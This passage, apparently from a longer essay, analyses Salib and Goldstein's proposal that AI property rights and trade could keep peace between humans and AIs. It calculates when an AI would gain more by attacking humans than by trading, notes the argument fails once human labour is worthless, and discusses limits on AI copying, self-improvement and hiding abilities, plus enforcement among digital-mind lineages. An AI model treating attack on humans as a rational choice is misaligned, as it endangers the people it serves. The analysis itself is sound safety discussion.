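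This calculation ignores the possibility that trade will end. Salib and Goldstein are too optimistic in saying that valuing later deals less would generally just mean that more deals were needed. If each deal is worth 3 and has a probability d of being the last, the expected total is 3/d, however long the parties wish to continue. That exceeds 5,000 only if d is below 0.06%. If each deal were worth 30, the limit would be 0.6%. Peace therefore depends on both sides expecting a long and valuable trading relationship.

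Hostility weakens the argument further. A side that subtracts half of the other's gain from its own gets 1.5 from each deal and needs 3,334 deals to match the value of an attack. If it cares only about its lead, equal gains are worth nothing to it, so no number of such deals would be enough.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is the better choice as long as the chance that the other side attacks is below 50%. If trade is worth only 5,100, that chance must be below about 9%.

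Some evidence suggests that trade reduces hostility between groups. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received a chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. Studies linking trade to peace between nations outnumber those finding the opposite by about two to one. Only the trial is strong evidence that trade was the cause, and it measured voting rather than armed conflict. The European powers traded heavily with each other before they went to war in 1914.

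The biggest weakness of this argument is that it requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that people could still find work even if AIs did every job better. An AI that can earn 100 an hour from research gives up that income when it does maintenance, so it might pay a human to do the maintenance. But software can be copied, and if running another copy costs less than a human wage, the AI will use the copy. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails if human labour becomes worthless, or if an AI becomes so powerful that it would lose almost nothing by attacking.

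They would also deny AIs the right to copy themselves freely, improve themselves or keep their abilities private. The limit on copying is especially important because it keeps AI labour scarce and slows the shifts in power that can provoke a pre-emptive attack.

A commenter on *AI rights for human safety*, an online post about the article, asked whether AIs with property rights would end up owning everything. This outcome is consistent with the model, because an AI can prefer trade to war at every stage and still grow steadily richer than its human partners.

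Episode 44 of AXRP (2025), an interview with Peter Salib, covers further difficulties, including whether companies could profit from making AIs with rights. A developer has less reason to build an AI if it can't keep what the AI earns, although it might charge the AI for computing time. The interview also covers what counts as one AI. If a thousand copies shared a bank account, a court would have to decide whether a contract with one of them binds the rest.

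### Enforceable agreements among digital minds

An agreement between two lineages of digital minds could be easier to enforce than one between humans and AIs as a whole, because a third party might survive a conflict between the lineages. A court that controlled the hardware both lineages needed could enforce the agreement. The parties would not have to like each other, so a contract could restrain even a mind with no social drives.

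A deposit could help with the commitment problem that rapid copying creates. In the earlier example, B promises A 0.6 of the prize in each of four rounds, but becomes much stronger after the first. In round two, B could threaten war and take as much as 2.5 of the remaining 3, instead of the 1.2 it would keep under its promise, a gain of up to 1.3. If B had left a deposit worth more than 1.3 with a third party and would forfeit it by breaking the promise, B would lose more than it gained. The deposit could shrink to just over 0.9 in round three and 0.5 in round four.

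The deposit is large compared with the 1.6 that B would receive over all four rounds, and a new lineage might not own that much. The third party must also be strong enough to withhold the deposit from B. Joint inspection teams like Shulman's would require less wealth, but they only reveal that a side is breaking an agreement, so someone still has to act on the warning.

Self-sacrificing copies create another problem for enforcement. A court can deter a selfish mind by threatening to fine or delete it. Those threats won't deter a copy that would gladly die for its lineage, so the penalty has to fall on something the lineage values, such as its hardware. But punishing a whole lineage for what one copy did would hurt members who kept the agreement, and it would teach all of them that outsiders judge them by their ancestry.
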